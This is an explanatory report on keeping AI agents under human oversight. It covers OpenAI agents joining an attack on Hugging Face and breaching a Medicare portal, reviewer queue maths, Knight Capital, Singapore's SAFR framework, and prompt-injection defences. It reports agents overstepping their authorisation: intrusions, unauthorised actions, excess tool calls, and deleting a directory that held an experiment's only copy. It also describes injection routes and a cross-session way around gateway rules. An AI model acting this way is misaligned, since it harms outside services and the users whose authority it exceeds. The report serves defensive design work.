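OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack partly by luck. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company to have them replaced. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights Hugging Face's reply that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside account in its own investigation. Those shared details connected the agents to the attack, as a trace identifier would for a well-behaved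 agent.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort security signals and correlating the ones that looked real. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours rather than the usual days. Commercial models' safeguards had blocked the analysis because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore used an open-weight model on its own computers, and it advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

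Even good logs can be too large for people to read. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Its data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

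Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials, but these steps could not undo the copying of four private code repositories.

### The Medicare breach

The main failures in the Australian case were in noticing the breach and telling those affected. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents the government released in November, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

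The agent's run may have already ended by the time OpenAI knew about the breach, leaving nothing to pause. The portal still needed to be repaired, and only Services Australia could do that. About four weeks passed between OpenAI's record and its email, which left a known flaw open on a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or retained access, but someone else could have found the flaw during that time.

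Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes his apology and his conclusion that it is better "to inform, even with partial information". His conclusion seems right, because the people who run the affected service have its logs and can often establish the facts faster than the people whose agent caused the problem.

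Services Australia hadn't detected the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face found the intrusion into its own systems without OpenAI's help. A third-party service can't rely on the deployer to report what an agent has done, especially if the deployer doesn't know.

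The email was also slow to reach people. OpenAI sent it at 2:42 am to an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's security staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Before giving an agent access to another company's service, a deployer should find out whom to call in an emergency, including at night.

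OpenAI is now searching old runs for similar incidents, and it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated GPUs and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few deployers could afford that, which is a good reason to monitor agents while they are running.

OpenAI now also has an alarm that goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, Kwon told the inquiry. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The Australian government is considering making such reports mandatory, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would support this.

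## What happens when agents act faster than people can review?

When an agent proposes actions faster than people can review them, the actions either wait or go ahead without review. At 90 seconds a review, one person can handle 40 requests an hour. Reviewing all 100 of the refund agent's hourly refunds would take 2.5 people working without a break, and reviewing all 300 of its hourly writes would take 7.5. Because the agent runs day and night, the shop would need reviewers 168 hours a week. If each employee works 40 hours, that means about 11 people for the refunds or 32 for all the writes.

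Reviewing every refund would also cost the shop more than it could save. Wages would come to $75 an hour, while wrong refunds cost $60 an hour if 1% of all refunds are wrong.

### Why a queue forms before the reviewer is full

A reviewer who can handle 40 requests an hour can still fall behind when an average of 38 arrive each hour, because they arrive unevenly. Several may come at once and have to wait, and the reviewer can't recover the idle minutes before they came.

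The simplest model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random and that the length of a review also varies at random. If a reviewer can complete μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the mean time from request to decision, including the review itself, is

1/(μ − λ) hours

as long as λ is smaller than μ. With μ at 40, the formula gives these results:

| Requests an hour | Share of the reviewer's time | Mean time to a decision | Decisions that take over 15 minutes |
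|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 1% |
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 35 | 88% | 12 minutes | 29% |
| 38 | 95% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 39 | 98% | 60 minutes | 78% |
| 40 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

When requests rise from 30 to 38 an hour, the reviewer's work increases by about a quarter, but the mean time to a decision becomes five times as long.

The model is crude. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the mean at 38 requests an hour would be about 16 minutes instead of 30. The figures are also long-run averages, and a queue that starts the day empty would take much longer than one shift to reach them. But real tickets come in bursts, which makes waits longer.

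Three reviewers sharing one queue could handle 100 refunds an hour with a mean time of just under four minutes. If one goes home ill, the other two can review only 80 an hour, and about 160 customers will be waiting by the end of an eight-hour shift.

A faulty agent can overwhelm any of these arrangements. If it proposes 1,000 refunds in a minute, one person would need 25 hours to review them. An approval gate would prevent incorrect payments, but customers with valid claims would have to wait while the reviewer worked through the invalid ones.

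### What waiting does to an approval

Suppose the gate cancels any request that has had no answer for 15 minutes. If cancelled requests stay on the reviewer's screen, at 38 requests an hour 61% of her decisions will come after the request has been cancelled. If the agent also resubmits each cancelled request, she will receive more work than she can finish. The gate should therefore remove expired requests from the queue, and the agent shouldn't resubmit them.

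Access tokens can also expire while a request waits for approval. If the software obtains a five-minute token when the agent proposes a refund, the token will expire before the decision in 43% of cases at 30 requests an hour and in 85% at 38. Longer-lived tokens would avoid this but make the agent harder to stop. It's better for the gate to obtain the token after approval.

Long waits also pressure reviewers to hurry. If the reviewer receives 38 requests an hour and spends 60 seconds on each instead of 90, her capacity rises to 60 an hour, and the mean time to a decision falls from 30 minutes to under three. Her manager can see the shorter queue immediately but may not learn about the extra mistakes for weeks.

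Those mistakes could cost more than another reviewer. Suppose the 38 refunds average $500, 1% of them are wrong, and hurrying reduces the share of wrong refunds the reviewer catches from 70% to 45%. The shop would lose about $48 more an hour, while a second reviewer would cost $30 an hour.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Securities firms have used software to send orders through electronic interfaces for decades, so trading has the longest record of automated action at speeds people can't follow. One of the worst failures of automated trading happened at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight's software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

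*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong at Knight Capital. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the days before the failure, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. The old code originally counted completed trades so that it would stop once it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't test the old code again, so when that code ran again, it didn't stop after filling an order.

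The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. One person reviewing the trades at 90 seconds each would have needed 100,000 hours. Reviewing the 212 original orders at the same pace would have taken about five hours, but wouldn't have helped because the orders had nothing wrong with them.

Knight had some warning. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old code by name. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

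Once trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up on Knight's main risk monitor. The monitor sent no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

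Knight had humans on the loop, but the program kept trading while the engineers looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

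Knight's software was ordinary code that repeated a single mistake, and an AI agent's mistakes may be more varied and harder to count. Still, the refund agent could fail in a similar way if it kept paying the same refund because it received no confirmation that the payment had gone through. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. The shop could similarly compare the refunds it has paid with their orders.

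### Limits on trades before they happen

Knight broke the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and which people in the industry call the market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that exceed limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period
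- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

People set the limits for these controls and check whether they work, but software applies them, so no one has to approve each order. Knight had several such controls, but they applied before orders reached SMARS, where the fault was. The SEC found that Knight needed adequate controls immediately before orders went to the market. For the refund agent, the equivalent controls would go in the last program that handles a refund before the payment processor receives it.

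The market access rule did not guarantee compliance. It had applied to Knight for more than a year, and the firm had assessed itself as compliant. In October 2011 Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement over the August failure, the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

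The European Union also has a rule for stopping trades. Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The regulation also requires a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

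The limit on repetition is closer to what Knight needed than the kill function, which can't reverse a completed trade. For the shop, a kill function would cancel refunds that the payment processor hasn't sent yet.

Trading controls also work well for payments, but less well for other actions. Software can compare an order's price with the current market price, or a refund with the price of the item, but it has no similar number for deciding whether an email is misleading.

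### Singapore's SAFR framework

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a proposal for controlling AI agents in finance that it wrote with banks and financial technology companies. MAS made the proposal because agents increasingly work "at speed beyond practical human intervention", according to its announcement, which appears in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, an international body, holds a similar view that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions does not scale, according to GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Board.

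SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and MAS does not expect firms to follow it as a condition of supervision, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) makes clear. It is a design that institutions can adapt, with a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and the resulting action. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) lists the parts of the checkpoint, and Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, gives more detail on how they work. If the shop used the same design for its refund agent, it would go like this:

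1. The shop writes a *mandate*, which specifies what the agent may do and within what limits. For example, the agent may refund the customer who wrote in, up to the price of her order.
2. For each refund, the agent's software prepares a *governance envelope*. This is a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence, including the tool calls it has made so far.
3. The checkpoint confirms the agent's identity against a register before it considers anything else.
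4. It then compares the refund with the shop's rules, which can come from internal policies, regulation, product terms and the user's own mandate. Some checks have a definite answer, such as whether the amount is within a limit. Others are a matter of probability, such as whether the evidence is good enough.
5. The checkpoint denies the refund, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or lets it go ahead with a flag for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe".
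6. It adds the result to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The entry includes the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and how long each stage took.

The four outcomes closely match the tiers described earlier (forbid, require approval, allow, and notify). Which outcome applies depends partly on how reversible the action is, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is new or unusual. A $60 refund for a lost parcel would probably go through, and a $2,000 one would go to a person. For a $60 refund to a customer who had already had three that month, the shop might choose "observe".

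Boksic reports that SAFR describes the way companies now escalate decisions to a person as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", and criticizes it for having no deadline and leaving no audit record. Knight's 97 emails fit this description well. But a better escalation format doesn't give the reviewer more time. If the checkpoint escalates 38 refunds an hour to one employee, customers will still wait half an hour on average. The log's timings would at least show the shop that a queue was forming.

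The governance envelope is a weak point if the agent writes it. A prompt injection could lead the agent to give a false but consistent account of its evidence, a problem that Boksic says SAFR acknowledges. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of API traffic. Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sound. According to Fintech News Singapore, firms can either have the agent produce the record itself or use a gateway that intercepts its outgoing API calls. The gateway seems safer, especially if it looks up the order and the courier's status itself.

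Companies have applied SAFR to treasury payments, reviewing wealth management documents, and drafting material for clients. These uses show that firms can fit the design to real work, but Rajah & Tann Asia reports no error rates for them, so they don't show how much harm the design prevents.

MAS has continued to develop the framework. In October, Tan (2026) reported in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that MAS had released open-source software showing how to implement SAFR. In November, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a "know your agent" protocol. According to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, the protocol will show a bank whom an agent represents and the agent's authority, mandate and reliability. The shop's payment processor currently receives a valid key and an amount. With a similar protocol,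 the request could also include the rule that the agent needs approval to refund more than $107.

Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that inspectors will eventually ask firms about SAFR, because they came to ask about earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS. This is an informed guess, and Baker McKenzie notes that SAFR does not anticipate the direction of future guidance.

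### Alternatives to approving every action

A deployer can keep people involved in fast actions without having them approve each one. The main methods preserve different kinds of human judgment:

| Method | What a person still decides | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | What the agent may do in general | Judgment of individual cases within the limits |
| Rate cap | How fast the agent may act, and whether to stop it | Speed during a genuine rush |
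| Holding period | Whether to cancel an action before it takes effect | Speed, and the protection of a default "no" |
| Batch review | Whether a group of actions looks right | Close attention to each action |
| Sampling | Whether the selected actions were right | Any check on the rest |

*Limits set in advance*, such as the thresholds and cumulative limits described earlier, take almost no effort to apply and work at any speed. However, they are only as good as the judgment of the people who set them without having seen the ticket.

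A *rate cap* slows the agent so that people have time to notice a fault. Suppose an employee takes ten minutes to stop the faulty agent from the earlier example, which pays a $100 refund every second. Without a cap, the shop loses $60,000. If the software releases at most one refund every 30 seconds, the shop loses $2,000. On an ordinary day, this cap would delay refunds by about a minute on average. After a holiday it could delay them for hours, and a manager would have to decide whether the rush was genuine before raising the cap. A rate cap also doesn't help when an agent makes mistakes at normal speed.

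With a *holding period*, the agent schedules an action and the software carries it out later unless someone cancels it. If the shop held refunds for an hour, it could cancel about 100 of them, worth $6,000, at any moment. In the earlier example, the agent misread a policy for one hour in every hundred, which cost the shop an average of $60 an hour. If each delay costs $0.50 in goodwill, holding 100 refunds an hour costs $50. The hold then pays for itself only if employees notice the fault in time at least five times out of six. The delay may cost much less, though, since card refunds often take days to arrive and many customers wouldn't notice another hour.

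A hold, like Railway's 48-hour delay, helps only if somebody checks the action before the hold ends. A one-hour hold would be little use at night unless an alert woke someone up. Holds are also unsuitable for urgent actions, such as freezing a stolen account.

*Batch review* works well with a hold. Once an hour, an employee could look through a list of all 100 refunds, sorted by customer, amount and reason. Ten minutes of her time would cost $5, compared with $75 for separate reviews. At six seconds per refund, she would probably miss a single false claim, but she might notice a pattern, such as many refunds going to one address. The software should let her remove individual refunds from the batch. Otherwise, she may approve a doubtful one to avoid delaying the other 99.

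*Sampling* gives a person time to examine a few actions properly. Reviewing five random refunds an hour would quickly reveal a fault that made every refund wrong, but a partial fault would take much longer to find. If 10% of refunds were wrong and the reviewer caught 70% of those she saw, she would take nearly three hours on average to find the first one. By then the agent would have paid about 29 wrong refunds, worth roughly $1,700. At the usual error rate of 1%, she would find one about every 29 hours, so a single error would be little evidence of a fault, but two in an afternoon would be worth investigating.

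The shop can combine these methods. Suppose ten refunds an hour are large enough to need approval. Approving them would take one employee 15 minutes, reviewing the batch another ten, and checking the sample seven and a half. She could do all of this in about 33 minutes of each hour, which would leave some time for a sudden rise in requests. Approving every write would take 7.5 people.

### What does human oversight cost?

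By one estimate, human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the running costs of an AI agent in banking. Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB uses this figure in a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, to argue that requiring approval too broadly can cancel out the savings from automation.

The figure comes from *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), an article by the consulting firm McKinsey. It applies to an agent performing a customer service task in banking and covers only variable costs, which rise with each run. Using the language model accounts for another 20 to 25% of these costs. The calculation leaves out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey attributes its figures to its own analysis and experience without describing a sample or method, so they are best treated as a consultant's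 estimate.

A percentage like this also depends on the other costs. Suppose the shop reviewed 15% of the refund agent's runs at $0.75 each, or about 11 cents per run on average. If the other variable costs were just under four cents per run, oversight would make up 75% of the total. If the model then became half as expensive to use, oversight's share would rise to about 86%, even though the shop would be spending the same amount on reviewers.

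An agent can still be economical when this share is high. In McKinsey's example, opening a bank account takes five to seven agents, overseen by two to four teams of people. McKinsey estimates that the total cost per customer could still fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30. It expects experts in risk and other fields to review 10 to 20% of agents' runs in this kind of work. If the shop reviewed the same share of the refund agent's runs, one employee would receive 10 to 20 requests an hour and could usually answer within three minutes.

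McKinsey also expects one bank employee to supervise 20 to 30 agents, according to Banking Dive. At 90 seconds a review, the employee could do only one or two reviews per agent each hour, which is enough to handle exceptions but not to approve ordinary actions.

### Can rules made in advance handle a new situation?

The main objection to replacing approvals with rules is that nobody can foresee everything. Suppose a courier's computer system breaks down and marks every parcel as lost. The agent would pay every refund because each one met the shop's conditions. A person who had heard about the breakdown would stop. Pan similarly says that banks' agents act faster than people can change the policies governing them. One bank executive told Pan that it would take more analysis to say whether a mandate could adapt while the agent was running.

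Defenders of rules can reply that a reviewer who arrives late can't handle a new situation either. This is true when actions go ahead without approval. Knight's employees could see that something was wrong, but they made it worse while they were trying to understand it. The reply is weaker when actions have to wait for approval, because the money doesn't move until the reviewer is ready. For most refunds, a slow human decision is only an inconvenience.

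A rule can still help in a new situation by detecting that something is unusual and holding the action for someone who might understand it. If the share of parcels marked as lost jumps from 2% to 60%, the shop's software can hold those refunds before anyone knows the cause. A rule that stopped SMARS when it traded more shares than customers had ordered would have prevented most of Knight's losses, even if nobody had found the old code. Such rules fail when the new situation looks normal, for example if the courier's fault affects only one small town. Sampling and holding periods give people another chance to catch those cases.

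The shop should also make its rules easy to tighten in an emergency. It could let any employee on duty lower a limit immediately but require a second person to raise one. Unnecessarily holding every refund for an hour would cost about $50 in goodwill, but wrongly removing a limit could cost thousands.

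## What does review miss when actions are chained?

Slowing an agent down doesn't help a reviewer if every call looks right on its own. The person who approves a refund sees that call and perhaps the order behind it, but usually not the other calls in the run or what another company's software will do once the refund goes through. Harm can come from a combination of steps, from an early mistake that later steps build on, from an approval that the agent applies too widely, or from a handover in which nobody checks the whole task.

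### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to summarize last month's complaints. The agent reads the customer list, writes a summary that includes names and addresses, and emails it to an outside consultant. A reviewer who judged each call separately could approve all three, because the agent has permission to read the list, write files and send email. *SafeToolBench* (2025), a set of risky requests for testing models, includes an example with only two calls, one to download the user's medical report and one to send it to a group of colleagues.

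In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) argues that the problem arises because most software checks each request against a fixed list of permissions and ignores what the agent has already done. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can therefore leak the documents, even though nobody meant to allow that.

### How errors accumulate

If each step has an independent chance *e* of an uncaught error, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is

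1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate *e* of 1% per call, the chance of at least one error is 7.7% over the refund agent's eight calls and 63% over a run of 100. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps, but treats this calculation only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error often leads to another.

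*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly errors depend on each other in 2,518 runs by agents doing software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong when the previous step was correct and 40.4% when it was wrong. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

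Suppose 1% of all steps are still wrong, but errors cluster, so that a step has a 40% chance of being wrong if the previous one was. Fewer runs would then contain an error, about 5% of eight-step runs and 46% of 100-step runs. But a 100-step run that went wrong would contain 2.2 errors on average, compared with 1.6 if errors were independent.

Dependent errors are also harder to see. If the refund agent opens the wrong order at its third call, the refund and the email will both match that order. An approver who compares the refund amount with the order total will find no mismatch. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looked correct. The shop's approval screen should therefore show both the order and how the agent got to it from the ticket.

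Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they had made a mistake. Coding agents recovered much more often than computer-use agents, because failing tests exposed their errors. The refund agent gets little feedback of this kind, since the payment processor will usually accept a refund on the wrong order. The shop can add a check in its software that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in.

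A successful result doesn't show that every step was safe. One benchmark scored a task as solved even though the agent, after running out of disk space, had deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Asking a model to review the whole run afterwards is of limited help. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of the software engineering runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model trained for the task did better, so it seems that models can learn to do this.

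### How consent stretches

The employee who approved the $2,000 sofa refund in the earlier example agreed to pay for one lost sofa. Suppose the agent then decides that the customer won't want the matching $90 footstool, so it cancels and refunds that too. This arguably helps sort out her complaint, but nobody agreed to it. Tying the approval to a hash stops the agent from using it for a different refund, but the footstool refund is below the $107 threshold, so it doesn't need approval.

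Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents overstep in this way. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases and ran them with four models, producing 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent did something the user hadn't authorised. This probably isn't the rate in ordinary use, because the tasks came from known cases of overstepping. The comparisons between conditions are more useful:

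- Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).
- Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5% and 17.6%).
- Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often than those that didn't (14.0% and 21.6%).

The last result doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often in easier cases. But the simulated user refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed, so asking at least gave the user a chance to refuse.

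Agents can stretch a user's consent to cover reading data as well as taking actions. One of the unwanted actions in Yan's experiment was reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this behavior in seven models that could call tools in areas such as banking and healthcare. A request to check a balance needs one call, but a model might also fetch the transaction history and card details. When requests were vague, the models called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary.

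The researchers suggest an explanation based on the cost of two kinds of mistake. If leaving out a needed call costs *m* and making an unnecessary one costs *u*, an agent that minimises its expected cost will make any call whose chance of being needed exceeds

*u* / (*u* + *m*)

If omitting a needed call seems nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the agent will make every call with more than a 10% chance of being needed. The researchers don't claim that models do this calculation, but the explanation fits their finding that vaguer requests led to more unnecessary calls.

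Precise permission seems to help a lot. Of the five prompt changes the researchers compared, only an exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced excess calls without also reducing necessary ones. Similarly, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code never overstepped on a set of harmless tasks when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, but did so 17.1% of the time without that statement. So "refund order 1182, up to $60, and email the customer" is a much safer instruction than "sort out this complaint".

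### How responsibility scatters

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as handing over authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, but software often passes on only the task and a credential.

Suppose an orchestrator tells a payment subagent to refund $60 on order 1182. The instruction arrives where a user's message would normally go. Anthropic says that in its coding tool, a reviewer that monitors only the subagent can't tell whether the user wanted the task, because every task looks fully authorised. If the orchestrator misread the ticket, the subagent will issue the wrong refund exactly as instructed.

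When different people review the orchestrator and the subagent, each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked. The orchestrator's reviewer sees it delegate a routine refund, and the subagent's reviewer sees it do what it was told. The shop needs to name one person responsible for the whole task, including the parts that its agents hand to others.

### Why prompt injection matters more in a chain

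A prompt injection is harmful only if the agent can do something harmful. Muruaga points out that an agent with no way to send messages can't leak a document, whatever the document says. In a chain, the agent that reads outside text may have little power, but the text can influence its output and, through that output, an agent with more power.

The source of a claim can also be lost as text passes between agents. A subagent that reads tickets might report "the customer is owed $600" to an orchestrator without saying that this is only a claim someone made in a ticket. The orchestrator may treat the statement as reliable because it came from another agent, and a reviewer further down the chain may never see the ticket.

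An agent usually reads more outside text in a longer chain too, which gives attackers more opportunities. In a competition that Muruaga cites, attackers made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded against all of them, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The refund agent receives 2,400 tickets a day. If 24 of them contained a prompt injection, attackers would succeed between about once every eight days and twice a day at these rates. Some tests of newer models have found much lower rates, but a shop can't assume that the rate is zero.

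### Approving a plan and forbidding combinations

One defence is to lock the plan before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote, then have software check each call against it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends giving the agent only the tool that the current step needs. If text in a ticket leads the model to try to export the customer list when the current step is to check the delivery status, the export tool isn't available.

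Planning the calls in advance suits the refund agent, because its eight calls hardly vary and the shop can write the plan once. It is much harder for a coding agent that has to investigate a fault before it knows what to do. A plan also leaves the calls' arguments open, so a ticket could still influence which order the agent refunds.

Another defence is to forbid certain combinations of actions. In Muruaga's design, a gateway keeps a history of each session and refuses any call that would complete a forbidden pair, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message. An attacker might avoid the pair by copying the data into a file and sending it through an internal channel, so the design also allows rules about longer sequences.

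Muruaga proves that these rules work if, for each harmful outcome, the list includes at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The gateway then refuses whichever action in the pair comes second. Making the list complete is harder. In one benchmark, the rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing a single pair from the list let 39.9% succeed.

In every run, the refund agent reads a customer's private record and then sends an external email, which is the same combination a thief would use. The shop can't forbid that combination without stopping the agent from doing its job, so it needs a narrower rule, such as allowing emails only to the address on the record the agent has just read.

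The history also covers only one session. In Muruaga's own tests, an attacker got past the rules by reading the data in one session and sending it in another. Since every ticket starts a new run of the refund agent, the shop would have to keep a history across runs to stop this.

### Tracking where data came from

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and carries them forward as software uses it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. One records whether the data is trustworthy, and the other how secret it is or who may read it.

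When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If *R* is the set of people who may read something and *t* is its level of trust, then

(*R*₁, *t*₁) combined with (*R*₂, *t*₂) gives (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, the lower of *t*₁ and *t*₂)

In the complaints example, only the shop's staff may read the customer list, but anyone may read the refund policy. Only staff may read a summary based on both. The software would refuse to email it to the consultant, even if the agent had reworded everything and given the file a harmless-sounding name.

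The software has to apply the labels before a call runs. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check based only on what the agent has read so far would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet.

Trust labels cause more trouble because it's hard to know which input influenced a model's output. A cautious system therefore treats everything the model writes after reading an untrusted ticket as untrusted. If payments require trusted arguments, the refund agent can never pay a refund.

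Kravchenko and colleagues deal with this by having a temporary copy of the agent read the untrusted text. The copy can return only an answer from a fixed list, and the main agent never sees the text. For a ticket, the list might be "not delivered", "damaged", "changed mind" and "other". Ordinary software could then look up the order and calculate the amount. A dishonest customer can still get the copy to answer "not delivered", but she can't make it ask for $600 or another customer's address.

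### What these defences prevent and what they cost

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that expose them to text planted to redirect them. *SPA* (2026) combines a plan made in advance with data tracking. Muruaga tested forbidden combinations together with a statement of the session's purpose, and inserted the harmful call directly instead of relying on the planted text to fool the model.

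| Defence | Harmful actions | Useful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Muruaga: forbidden combinations and a declared purpose (AgentDojo) | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0%, destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation, such as adding calendar events, from 90.5% to 12.1% | 13.9 percentage points fewer completed, or 8.6 fewer if a simulated person approved some of the blocked actions |
| *SPA*: plan alone (AgentDojo) | At most 0.4% of attacks succeeded | 53.0% completed |
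| *SPA*: plan and data tracking (AgentDojo) | No attack succeeded in 949 runs | 29.0% completed |
| Kravchenko and colleagues: data tracking with temporary copies (other benchmarks) | No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs | 64.2–91% completed |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the models, tasks and attacks differed. The two *SPA* rows are the most useful comparison. Adding data tracking stopped the last four successful attacks but also prevented almost half of the useful tasks. The tracking checks stopped about 53% of attempts, usually because the agent needed to use untrusted data as an argument to a more sensitive tool. That may be acceptable for an agent that can move large sums, but a shop would probably turn off a system that blocked half of its valid refunds.

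Data tracking doesn't always reduce an agent's usefulness this much. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a "modest loss in utility" on the same benchmark. A defence can even help an agent finish its work under attack. *DRIFT* (2025) tests a defence based on rules that can change during a run. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's task completion fell from 78.3% to 73.4% without attacks, but rose from 52.8% to 64.2% under attack.

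Muruaga's results call for some caution because he worked alone, used synthetic tasks and wrote separate rules for each part of the benchmark. Also, when he compared his system with Progent, an existing system that applies handwritten policies to individual tools, both stopped every attack, and Progent's agents completed slightly more tasks. At least on this benchmark, careful rules for single calls may work about as well as rules for combinations of calls.

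Neither kind of rule stops a harmful action that falls within the agent's ordinary permissions, such as issuing a $60 refund on a false claim. In another of Muruaga's tests, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one such action still succeeded.

### Credentials for delegated work

An agent should never be able to give another agent more authority than it has, a principle called *scope attenuation*. For example, the shop might let an orchestrator refund any order up to $107. The orchestrator could then give its payment subagent a token that permits one refund on order 1182, up to $60, within five minutes. If an injection misdirects the subagent, it can use that token to refund at most $60 on that order.

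Tokens can carry other conditions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a credential that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation that works only in one region, that an agent can pass on only a fixed number of times, or that several people must authorise.

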